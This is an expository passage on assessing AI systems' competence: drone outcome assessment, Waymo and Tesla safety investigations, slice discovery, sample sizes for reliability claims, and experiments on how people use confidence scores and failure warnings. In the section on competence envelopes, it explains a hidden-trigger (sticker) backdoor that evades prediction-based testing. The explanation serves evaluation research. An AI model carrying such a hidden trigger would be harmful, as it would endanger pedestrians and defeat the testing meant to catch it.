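The framework has a readability problem similar to MindfuL's. Its five factors show where a weakness lies, but a busy supervisor may want one number. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the lowest of the five could serve as a summary. That would be cautious, but without access to the details, the supervisor couldn't tell whether the problem was a hard road network or a planner that had too little time. A 2022 user study and several other experiments have tested whether people make better decisions with such reports.

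### A drone in calm and windy weather

The truck's designers can write its model by hand, but a model of a real aircraft usually has to be learned from data. In *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) trained a neural network to predict what happens after each action. The network forecasts an entire run from a single initial observation by feeding each prediction into the next. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible outcomes. They trained the network on random actions so that it could assess any policy, including one written later.

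One example of a system's report on its own competence is "80% confidence in reaching the target location within 10 minutes". Like a language-model agent's forecast, this is a confidence score for a whole task, and the time limit gives it a clear standard of success.

In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (2025), Conlon, Acharya and colleagues applied outcome assessment to a simulated drone with a 2.6-metre wingspan. DARPA helped fund the work. The drone had 60 seconds to pass within 25 metres of as many of six targets as possible. It planned its flight using a model trained on 40,000 simulated one-minute flights with random actions.

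The earlier version of outcome assessment used total reward, which means little to someone who did not design the reward system. Conlon and colleagues replaced it with three outcomes that an operator would recognise: the battery charge left at the end, the time to the first target and the number of targets visited. They also changed the formula so that meeting the standard exactly counts as a small gain.

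The drone flew 25 simulated flights in still air and 25 in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second. It ended with an average battery charge of 52% in still air and 27% in the wind. It almost always visited three targets in still air, but anywhere from none to four in the wind. It reached its first target after an average of 17 seconds in still air and 16 in the wind, although the times varied more in the wind, which sometimes sped it up.

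A verbal scale turns the assessments into labels, from "very bad" for −0.5 or below to "very good" for anything above 0.5. Conlon and colleagues show how the drone's software would answer an operator's questions:

| Question | Still air | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least 40% of the battery be left? | Very good | Very bad |
| Will the drone reach a target within 20 seconds? | Very good | Very good |
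| Will it visit at least three targets? | Very good | Fair |
| Will it visit at least four targets? | Very bad | Very bad |

Before launch, an operator can check the wind forecast against the table and see that wind matters a great deal for the battery but hardly at all for reaching a first target quickly. A calibrated score for each image from the drone's camera would not provide this information.

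However, the labels can suggest more certainty than they should. Conlon and colleagues define "very good" as a high certainty of success. In still air, the battery charge averaged 52%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If the charges followed a bell curve, the chance of finishing with at least 40% would be only about 70%. The assessment would still be nearly 0.6, which counts as "very good", because successful flights would exceed the standard by more than unsuccessful ones missed it. An operator who relied on that label and did not plan for a low battery could have trouble on about three flights in ten.

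The assessment is also slow to update. Simulating a set of flights took about 47 seconds on a laptop, most of the mission's length. A ground robot can stop while its software recalculates, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air. Conlon and colleagues leave faster updates and tests on real aircraft to future work.

### Errors in the model of the world

Outcome assessment relies on simulated runs, so an error in the simulation becomes an error in the statement. If the truck's model puts the chance of escaping the gang at 90% but the true figure is 70%, the version that counts only successes and failures gives an assessment of 0.8 when it should be 0.4. Running a million simulations instead of a thousand would make the estimate of 0.8 more precise but would not correct it.

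Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, give detailed calculations for two factors and note that both assume that the model describes the task perfectly and that the system has understood the user's wishes. The factor for model validity is meant to test the first assumption by comparing predictions with records of actual runs, but there are no such records before the first delivery on a new road network.

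The drone study could not reveal such an error either. Its 25 flights in each kind of weather used the same simulator that supplied the training data, and Conlon and colleagues did not check the assessments against a separate set of flights. The wind was also constant in each experiment, so the results don't cover gusts. The study shows that the method can turn simulated flights into sensible answers, but not that a real drone would behave as predicted.

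Israelsen and colleagues' framework also assumes that a machine can perceive where it is, and assesses only how well it decides what to do. MindfuL's published test assessed a network's estimates of distance but not a vehicle's route planning. A real vehicle can fail at perception or planning, so an operator would need assessments of both, and some idea of how errors in one affect the other.

Outside checks are therefore necessary, and Israelsen and colleagues recommend the Brier score, where lower is better. If the truck's software predicts a 90% chance of escape and the truck escapes on 70 of 100 real deliveries, the score is 0.25. An accurate forecast of 70% would have scored 0.21. Comparing 90% with 70% would reveal the same overconfidence, but either way the company would already have lost 30 loads of doughnuts.

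The percentages in a competence statement thus need calibration as much as confidence scores do. Developers need to compare predictions with outcomes separately for each condition the statement names, because calibration over all flights together could hide poor results in wind, just as the pedestrian detector's single score hid its poor results in rain.

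## Finding failure regions and the number of trials a claim needs

People can find where a system fails by listing conditions in advance and testing the system under each one, or by collecting its errors and looking for what they have in common. Carmakers usually use the first method, and machine-learning researchers have built software for the second. Both methods produce claims that someone has to test, and the number of trials needed grows fast with the number of conditions.

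### Conditions listed in advance

For an automated vehicle, the list is called the operational design domain. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines this as the conditions under which a system is designed to function, such as certain places, roads, weather and times of day. ISO 34503 (2023) gives developers common terms for writing the list and sorts conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements (for example, junctions, weather and other traffic, respectively).

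An operator can check most of these conditions before a trip, which makes the design domain a good start for a competence statement. But "designed to function" doesn't give a success rate, and the list of conditions doesn't show how many trials support it. The list also shares a weakness with multicalibration, because somebody has to think of each condition. The vehicle must also recognise a condition it can't handle and respond sensibly.

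### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's robotaxis have driven past closure signs and between cones into freeway construction zones, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. In six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

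Waymo gave two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A calibrated score for "this is a construction zone" might have helped with the first problem but not the second.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and by June 29 it had installed new software on all its driverless vehicles. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and another three on November 9, none of which caused a collision or an injury. California barred Waymo from its freeways from November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's motor vehicle department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite Waymo's corrective actions.

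Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets. It announced a new recall on November 20, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and on November 30 Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

A competence statement written in April could have correctly warned about signed ramp closures, but it would not have covered the cones in May. A broader warning about "construction zones" would have covered both, along with every zone the cars drove through correctly. The July filing lists incidents but not the number of closures the cars handled properly, so a reader can't calculate a failure rate from it.

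A system can recognise a dangerous condition and still respond badly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes an empty car that detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, judged that it might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This added a restriction to the design domain that a planner can check against a forecast before sending out a car.

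The regulator, NHTSA, has asked Tesla for something close to a competence statement. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) relies on cameras, and separate software is supposed to detect when their view is poor and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles.

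In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how far away its system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked which conditions of reduced visibility the system cannot recognise, but Tesla can identify only those it has already discovered. Discovering them depends on records, and Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

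### Searching among the errors

Slice discovery is a way to find conditions that nobody listed. A slice is a group of cases with something in common, and the software looks for slices with many errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues published one such algorithm, Domino, in 2022. For an image classifier, it works as follows:

1. A network trained on pictures and their captions converts each test image into a vector, a long list of numbers. Images with similar content get similar vectors, and a caption gets a vector close to those of the pictures it describes.
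2. Domino assumes that the images come from a fixed number of slices. Each slice has a typical vector, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions.
3. It estimates how well each image fits each slice, updates the slices to match the images assigned to them, and repeats this until the slices settle.
4. It keeps the slices in which the true labels and the predictions differ most.
5. To describe a slice, it subtracts the average vector of the whole class from the average vector of the slice. It then searches a large collection of phrases for those whose vectors point most nearly in the direction of the difference.

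The fit in the third step is proportional to

P(slice) × P(vector | slice) × [P(label | slice) × P(prediction | slice)]^γ

Ordinary clustering would use only the first two factors and group images that look alike. The last factor also groups images by the kind of mistake the classifier makes on them, and a larger γ gives this factor more weight. Without the last factor, snowy and dry street scenes might end up in one slice because both show streets. If γ is too large, a slice may contain images that have only the kind of mistake in common.

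The subtraction in the fifth step removes what the whole class shares. If the class is stop signs, the phrase "a stop sign" describes every image in it, so it is useless as a warning. After the subtraction, the closest phrase might be "snow".

### Naming the right region

A description can fit a slice perfectly and still be wrong about the model. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. The researchers trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photos and chose five kinds of object, including giraffes, skis and broccoli. The students saw up to 20 photos from each slice, with the network's misses marked, and wrote down where they thought it performed badly. The study used people because earlier research had found that software often produced nonsensical descriptions.

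The slices came from Domino, from another algorithm called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the network's misses. The students did not know which. Each student described 12 slices, which gave 180 hypotheses.

Johnson and colleagues then looked for photos that matched each hypothesis. They used software to rank the candidates and picked up to 40 matches by hand. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photos of that object in general.

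| Source of the photos | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random misses | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random misses was statistically significant. Domino was useful, but more than a quarter of the failure regions that people named with its help were wrong by this standard. A company that acted on one of those might collect photos of snow for a model that already works well in snow.

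The students' descriptions fitted about 13 out of 20 photos when an algorithm had chosen the photos, compared with 9 when the photos were random misses. But hypotheses that fitted at least 15 photos were no more likely to be correct (60%) than all hypotheses based on the two algorithms (61%).

This makes sense, because the algorithms look for errors and may leave out similar cases that the model got right. Suppose a data set has 200 photos of giraffes behind fences and the network misses 20 of them. An algorithm might put those 20 in a slice that everyone would describe as "giraffes behind fences". Every photo in the slice would be an error, yet the network finds 90% of the giraffes behind fences in the data set.

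People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each slice. All three agreed on only a quarter of the slices that the algorithms produced, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%.

Johnson and colleagues kept a hypothesis if they found at least 15 matching photos. An accuracy near 50% measured on 15 photos can easily be off by 25 percentage points, so some of the verdicts may be due to chance. For 44 of the 180 hypotheses, they could not find 15 photos, and an operator checking a rare condition would have the same difficulty finding examples. Radiologists looking at X-rays may also do better than students looking at giraffes, because radiologists know what tends to cause trouble.

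### Competence envelopes

Both approaches use the system's record on available cases, so neither can find a failure whose trigger never appears in those cases. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, by Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), states this limit as a theorem and proposes a remedy called a competence envelope.

The proof compares two models, such as two pedestrian detectors that are identical except that the second answers "no pedestrian" whenever a particular sticker is in view. If no test image contains the sticker, both detectors give the same output on every image, so their accuracy, calibration and confidence on the test are identical. Once the sticker appears on the streets, the second detector misses people.

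Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that no test based only on predictions from before deployment can tell such models apart better than chance. An inspector would have to examine how the model works, for example by measuring how sensitive its output is to each part of the input. They add that the difference is still hard to detect if the trigger is very rare in the test data rather than absent. They don't claim that most real models contain such a trigger, but Brom's fake-news detector, which relied on punctuation, had a similar flaw.

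The theorem is as much a problem for competence statements as for confidence scores. Both detectors would have the same success rate in rain, in the dark and under every other condition tested, so their competence statements would be identical too.

The envelope therefore requires two guarantees. If ω stands for a set of operating conditions, it is

K(α, β) = {ω : C(ω) ≥ 1 − α and F(ω) ≥ 1 − β}

C measures the reliability of the predictions, for example how often prediction intervals contain the true value. F measures how closely the model's pattern of sensitivities matches a reference pattern. The conditions vary in how far the data have drifted from the original data, how scarce the data are, how contaminated they are, and how short the system is of resources such as memory. As any one of these stresses increases, the envelope ends where the first guarantee fails. In the experiments, the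 guarantee on predictions failed under drift, and the guarantee on explanations failed when data were scarce or the model was compressed.

A monitor that needs no labels can estimate whether a system has left the envelope. On texts about climate change, the monitor's readings had a rank correlation of 0.90 with errors up to six years later. Letting the system abstain when the monitor raised an alarm cut its errors by 28%.

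An operator would still have to translate the envelope into something they can check. A dispatcher cannot get tomorrow's drift from a weather forecast, or decide from "low drift" whether to send a car out in fog. The second guarantee also depends on a sound reference pattern, because a model that relied on the sticker from the start could match its own reference perfectly. Users of a paid online service usually cannot access the model's internals, so the vendor or an outside auditor would have to inspect them.

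### What a claim costs in trials

Suppose developers want to claim with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1% of cases under one condition. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of n trials without a failure would be

0.99^n

A system that fails at least 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 independent trials without a failure. If the system passes all 299, the developers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. For low failure rates, the number of trials needed at this confidence level is roughly 3 divided by the rate.

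| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

A test that allows one failure needs 473 trials for the 1% claim, and one that allows two needs 628. Developers have to choose the test beforehand, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they keep testing until the record looks good enough.

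Good systems also often fail the test that allows no failures. A system that fails in 0.5% of cases has half the failure rate the claim allows, but only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

Testing every combination of conditions multiplies the number of trials needed. Five yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness, glare, roadworks and heavy traffic, make 32 combinations. Testing each combination 299 times takes 9,568 trials, and with ten conditions the total is over 300,000. Even a system that fails only once in 1,000 cases would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing all 9,568 trials without a failure.

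The number of trials needed also depends on how the developers use the results. If they publish a claim only when all 32 combinations pass, 299 trials for each are enough, because any bad combination has at most a 5% chance of passing. But if they list whichever combinations pass, each bad one adds to the risk of a wrong listing. In the worst case, where all 32 have a failure rate of exactly 1%, the probability that at least one passes is 80%. Keeping that risk below 5% takes 641 trials for each combination, or about 20,500 in total.

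Some designs need fewer trials. Six well-chosen combinations of five conditions cover every possible pair of settings, such as rain with darkness or rain without it, and testing them takes about 1,800 trials. But this could miss a failure that occurs only when rain, darkness and roadworks coincide. Simulators make it easier to run many trials, provided that the simulated rain resembles real rain in the ways that affect the system.

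The arithmetic also holds only if the trials are independent and typical of the condition. Three hundred drives down the same wet street in one evening are closer to a single trial than to 300. A record compiled with an old version of the software may also not apply to the new one. After June, for example, Waymo's cars needed a new record at closed lanes.

It takes far fewer trials to show that a system fails often than to show that it rarely fails. Suppose a system normally fails in 1% of cases but fails in three of five trials in fog. Chance is a poor explanation, because at a 1% failure rate, five independent trials would include three or more failures only about once in 100,000 times. A handful of independent trials can therefore justify a warning about a severe failure region, while removing the warning after a fix may take hundreds.

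### Two cars on a rainy night

The same reasoning applies to the rider in DARPA's example, choosing between a car with 90% accuracy over more than 1,000 runs and one with 99% accuracy over fewer than 100. A success rate that rounds to 99% over fewer than 100 runs means the car made exactly one error in 67 to 99 runs. The table gives the range of true success rates consistent with each record, using exact 95% intervals, and adds a third car with few runs and no errors.

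| Record | Observed success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |
| 98 of 99 | 99% | 94% to almost 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |

The second car is better, despite its shorter record. Its interval lies entirely above the first car's, and even with 67 trials the two intervals would only just meet. The rider would be wrong to prefer the first car merely because its record has 1,000 trials.

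The third car's perfect record supports only the claim that its success rate is at least about 83%. A car with a true rate of 83% would still complete 20 trials without an error about one time in 40. The interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A claim about only the lower limit, like the one behind the figure of 299 trials, would put that limit at 86%. The rider can't tell whether this car is better or worse than the first.

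More trials also expose a car to more rare hazards, a benefit these intervals don't measure. Suppose something unusual happens on one rainy night in 200, such as a person crawling out of a crashed car, and that each trial took place on a different night. The second car, with 99 trials, has a 61% chance of never having met such an event. For the first car, with 1,000 trials, the chance is below 1%. The second car has the better average, but its developers probably know less about rare hazards. A rider might reasonably want to know what kinds of night each record includes, which the percentages and counts don't show.

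### Failure regions that are not there

Searching many groups of cases for failure regions tends to turn up false ones, because a model will do badly on some groups by chance. Suppose an image classifier has an error rate of 10% everywhere, so it has no failure regions. An analyst divides the test images into 1,000 separate groups of 50 and looks for groups with an error rate of at least 20%. Each group has about a 2.5% chance of reaching that level, so the analyst should expect to find about 25 false failure regions. The analyst will probably be able to give some of them plausible names, since people are good at seeing what a set of images has in common.

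Retesting the groups on fresh cases solves most of this problem. If the analyst collects 50 new labelled cases for each of the 25 groups, 1,250 in total, fewer than one group on average will reach 20% again by chance alone. Perez-Lebel and colleagues used the same safeguard in their search for grouping loss. Real failure regions usually look a little better on the second measurement too, because the search tends to pick out groups that had bad luck the first time.

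A false failure region may keep a hospital from using a tool on patients it would have served well, or put a human driver in a self-driving car that didn't need one. A competence statement that lists failure regions should therefore include how many groups the developers searched and how the system performed on fresh cases from each region.

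## Experiments on how people use scores and descriptions of failure

Calibrated scores and true statements about where a system fails are useful only if people make better decisions with them. In experiments, people usually respond to both, but their decisions improve less often. Most participants have been crowd workers, who do short online jobs for small payments, usually on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

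### Following a score without gaining from it

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early experiment in which 72 crowd workers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about the person, such as age and occupation, made their own prediction, and then decided whether to use it or a model's. Half of them also saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it is right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores closely matched the model's accuracy.

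When the model's confidence was above 80%, workers who could see the score chose the model's prediction significantly more often than workers who couldn't. Below 80%, the two groups differed little. Workers without scores relied on the model about equally at every level of confidence. The effect was similar for workers who had to hand a case over to the model without seeing its prediction.

The workers' final accuracy, however, did not improve significantly. On their own they were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. People also did worse on the cases where the model was less accurate. A typical worker could therefore do no better than accept every prediction, so the scores could help very little. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scores might improve decisions where people have information that the model lacks.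 They told some workers that the model lacked one fact, marital status, but this made no significant difference. With only nine people in each of eight conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Later results are mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that displaying confidence levels helped people follow a system more when it was right and less when it was wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with an AI partner, and the partner's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. Explanations increased appropriate switching by 12% when they pointed to specific evidence in the question, which people can check for themselves, unlike a score.

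People may also trust their own judgment too much to use an AI's stated accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, participants were right on only 49.8% of the questions. The more confident they had been beforehand, the less likely they were to accept an answer that contradicted theirs. Explanations then raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

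### Whether calibration itself makes a difference

A score can influence people without being calibrated, so finding out what calibration adds takes another kind of experiment. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed each group of crowd workers a different version of a neural network's probabilities. In one task, 150 people saw the chance of rain on 20 days and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and saw the chance that each of 20 borrowers would repay.

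Recalibration reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. But people's actions correlated about as closely with the original scores as with the calibrated ones, and their reported trust did not differ significantly between the two.

Nizri and colleagues then tried a correction based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. According to this theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low probabilities as higher. A stated probability p feels like

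w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The researchers used a γ of 0.71, at which a stated 90% feels like 79%. To compensate, they displayed more extreme numbers, showing a calibrated 80% as about 94%. In both tasks, people's actions correlated significantly more strongly with these numbers than with ordinary calibrated scores.

The displayed numbers are no longer calibrated, because a prediction shown as 94% is correct only 80% of the time. That would be a problem if someone entered the number into a program that compares it with an acceptance threshold.

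The finding that calibration made no difference is also weaker than it sounds. A correlation measures how closely actions follow scores, not whether the actions are good. If calibrated scores had raised everyone's readiness to cancel by one point on the five-point scale, the correlation would have stayed the same. Each group also had only 30 or 35 people.

### A calibrated score in a card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested their theory that a calibrated score helps more when it fits the user's own confidence. Their 703 participants played a card game of 24 rounds. In each round, they saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the whole pile. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. They gained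 a point for a correct guess and lost one for a wrong guess, and each point was worth 12 pence.

Three groups of about 100 people received the same perfectly calibrated scores but saw different cards. For example, if 54% of a pile was red and the AI gave red a 46% chance, the game tended to show the least aligned group too many black cards, so the player and the AI would both wrongly lean towards black. A second group tended to see too many red cards, and a third saw an unbiased sample.

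Players who first guessed the less likely colour were at least 15 percentage points more likely to correct the guess if they were in one of the two better-aligned groups. A score's usefulness can therefore vary a lot while its calibration stays the same. But the researchers varied alignment by changing what the players knew, so the difference between groups does not come from the scores alone.

A cleaner test comes from another group, whose players saw cards selected in the same way as in the least aligned group. The researchers had adjusted this group's scores by multicalibration, using players' levels of confidence as the groups and data from 302 other players. The adjustment raised the share of best guesses by only about 2 percentage points, and the evidence was weak for rounds in which the first guess was poor. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez think that more data or a finer adjustment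 might produce a larger gain.

### Miscalibrated scores as teachers

Using a score can also affect how people judge later cases without it. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in photographs were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They practised on 100 cells with the correct answers, then on 100 cells with the output of a neural network that was 94% accurate. Finally, they judged 180 cells without help.

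The network's original probabilities were less extreme than its accuracy warranted. A hundred people saw these probabilities, and another hundred saw recalibrated ones, more than 80% of which were at most 10% or at least 90%. The rest saw only the word "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the people who had seen the cautious, miscalibrated probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error, measured by the reliability part of the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to about 0.04, while it hardly changed in the other two groups. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 percentage points in every group, from just under 70%, with no clear difference between the groups. The people who saw the cautious probabilities seem to have learned to be less certain in general, without learning which cells were difficult.

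Novices were right about 70% of the time, but nearly half of their answers were probabilities of 10% or less or 90% or more. That much certainty is justified for a calibrated network with 94% accuracy, but it was not for them. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) uses "confidence alignment" to mean that people's confidence in themselves moves towards an AI's. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an experiment with about 200 people, participants were also more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain. Explaining the AI's uncertainty did not change how confident they were.

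The final test in the blood-cell experiment took place without the AI, so the experiment doesn't show that miscalibrated scores improve decisions while people are using a system. The test was also part of the same session, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasts. The researchers recommend keeping the calibrated probability available and clearly labelling any softened version for learners.

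### Discovering failure regions by experience

People can use scores to decide how much to rely on each output. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people learn where a system fails by having crowd workers play a game about an assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommended whether each object was defective. Accepting a correct recommendation earned the player 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. The player could instead press a button to get the right answer, with no gain or loss.

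These payments let us calculate what knowing a failure region is worth. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, accepting every recommendation earns nothing on average, because 0.8 × 4 cents equals 0.2 × 16 cents. A calibrated score of 0.8 on every object would therefore not increase a player's earnings. A player who knew exactly which objects Marvin got wrong could refuse those and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. A score that was high for every correct recommendation and low for every wrong one would allow the same earnings.

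Nobody told the players where Marvin failed, so they had to work it out from the results. In one player's game, Marvin failed on small circles. The player first learned to refuse small red circles, was then surprised by failures on small blue ones, and only later realised that colour didn't matter.

Players earned more when one combination of features, such as "red and square", described all the failures than when it took two. They generally earned less when objects had more visible features. Bansal and colleagues also found that failure regions were easier to learn when Marvin failed on every object in them than when it failed on only some. Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the results of the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players. The results therefore describe the more successful players and probably make learning look easier than it is for most people.

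Once people have learned where an AI fails, an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a game of 150 objects in which the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. Some players benefited because the old failure region shrank, for example from blue squares to small blue squares. For others, the update introduced new failures, and they earned less than players who kept the old, less accurate AI.

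Real models can also improve overall while failing on cases they used to get right. Bansal and colleagues trained a model on 200 examples to predict deaths in hospital, then trained a new version on 5,000. The AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the new version got wrong 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. A doctor who had learned when to trust the old version would have had to relearn much of that.

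People may not always care whether a tool fails on easy or hard tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

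The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the same success rates had applied to the participants' own requests, using the tool would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids therefore fell by much less than the change in error rate would justify. The average bid was only 1 cent lower after errors on simple diagrams than after errors on complex ones, and the difference was not significant. That comparison measures overall willingness to use the tool, not whether people bid less for the particular kinds of diagram that the tool got wrong.

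### Working around planted failures

People can do more with a failure region than avoid using the system there. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) studied this as part of DARPA's Explainable AI programme. Players of a small custom game in StarCraft II defended a base with two groups of five soldiers. They could control both groups or hand one to an AI in which the researchers had planted failures. One rule made the AI stop attacking when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Such failures made the AI perform poorly in about a third of the attack waves.

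Players first defended the base alone, then with the AI, and then with it again after studying explanations of its behaviour. After the explanations, they understood better when the AI would fail, made better decisions about when to use it, and scored higher. The researchers found no significant evidence of improvement before the explanations. Players often moved their own soldiers to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter, so that the AI would keep working. A confidence score of 20% might have led them to take over from the AI, but it would not have given them the idea of drawing the enemies away.

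The experiment did not test a description of failures on its own. Players could also replay games, see what would have changed the AI's actions, and look at a graph of the AI's predictions of its own performance. An experimenter guided them through the display and asked them to read explanations aloud. Any of these, or extra practice, might have contributed to the gain.

Some players refused to believe correct explanations because no human would fail that way. Others saw a few failures and decided the AI was terrible. The researchers had recruited people who had played the game for 50 to 100 hours, which may have made their expectations harder to change. Showing players clear examples of good and bad behaviour side by side helped.

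### Warnings beside the cases

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports the most direct test of written descriptions. The researchers recruited 225 crowd workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers with warnings about types of case that the AI handled badly. The researchers excluded 16 people, most for failing an attention check.

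The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that everyone would see the same number of errors. Each task had 30 cases. Twenty were ordinary, and the AI got 19 of these right. The other ten were split evenly between two failure regions, and the AI got two right in one region and one right in the other. The warnings gave either the AI's accuracy for a given type of case or how often it confused two classes.

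| Task | Failure regions | Effect of AI with warnings on overall accuracy, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Short reviews; reviews with many exclamation marks | Higher by 6 to 22 percentage points |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | Higher by 0 to 16 percentage points |

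The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The gains in two tasks are promising, but they compare people who had an AI and warnings with people who had neither. People with the AI and warnings did not differ significantly in overall accuracy from people with the AI alone in any task. In the satellite task, people were already right about 90% of the time without help, so there was little room for improvement.

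The warnings clearly helped with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, because they accepted its mistakes. Those who also saw warnings did not have this problem.

In the hotel task, warnings did not improve accuracy on the cases where they appeared, although people could have used them effectively. A review is either real or fake, so when an AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Anyone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a warning appeared, and accepted it otherwise, would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right, or 87%. On average, participants did worse than the 73% they would have got by accepting every answer. Cabrera and colleagues think people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Recommending an action might have helped.

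Much of the gain came from the cases without warnings. Cabrera and colleagues report that people who saw warnings on other cases relied on the AI more in these. They suggest that the warnings made the AI's errors look predictable and the rest of its work more reliable. The statistical support is limited. On the ordinary bird pictures, for example, accuracy did not differ significantly between people with warnings and people with the AI alone.

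If the effect is real, it could be harmful outside the laboratory. The AI in this experiment was right on 95% of the cases without warnings, so relying on it for those cases was sensible. But a real list of failure regions may be incomplete, and people might then take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. No participant faced a failure region that the warnings had left out.

The warnings had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it, or whether they would use it again. However, accuracy rose significantly over the 30 cases only for people with warnings, and only in the hotel and bird tasks.

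### Teaching the regions beforehand

Another option is to describe the AI's failure regions to people before they start work. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated this in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their software compares people's decisions with the AI's and looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group, checking its description against examples inside and outside the group. People study the resulting rules during training.

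The training made people working with the AI 5.2% more accurate at spotting traffic lights in noisy images than people without training. It had no effect when people answered multiple-choice questions, and showing them recommendations about when to use the AI, without training, made their results worse. A correct description of a failure region may therefore help in one task but not in another.

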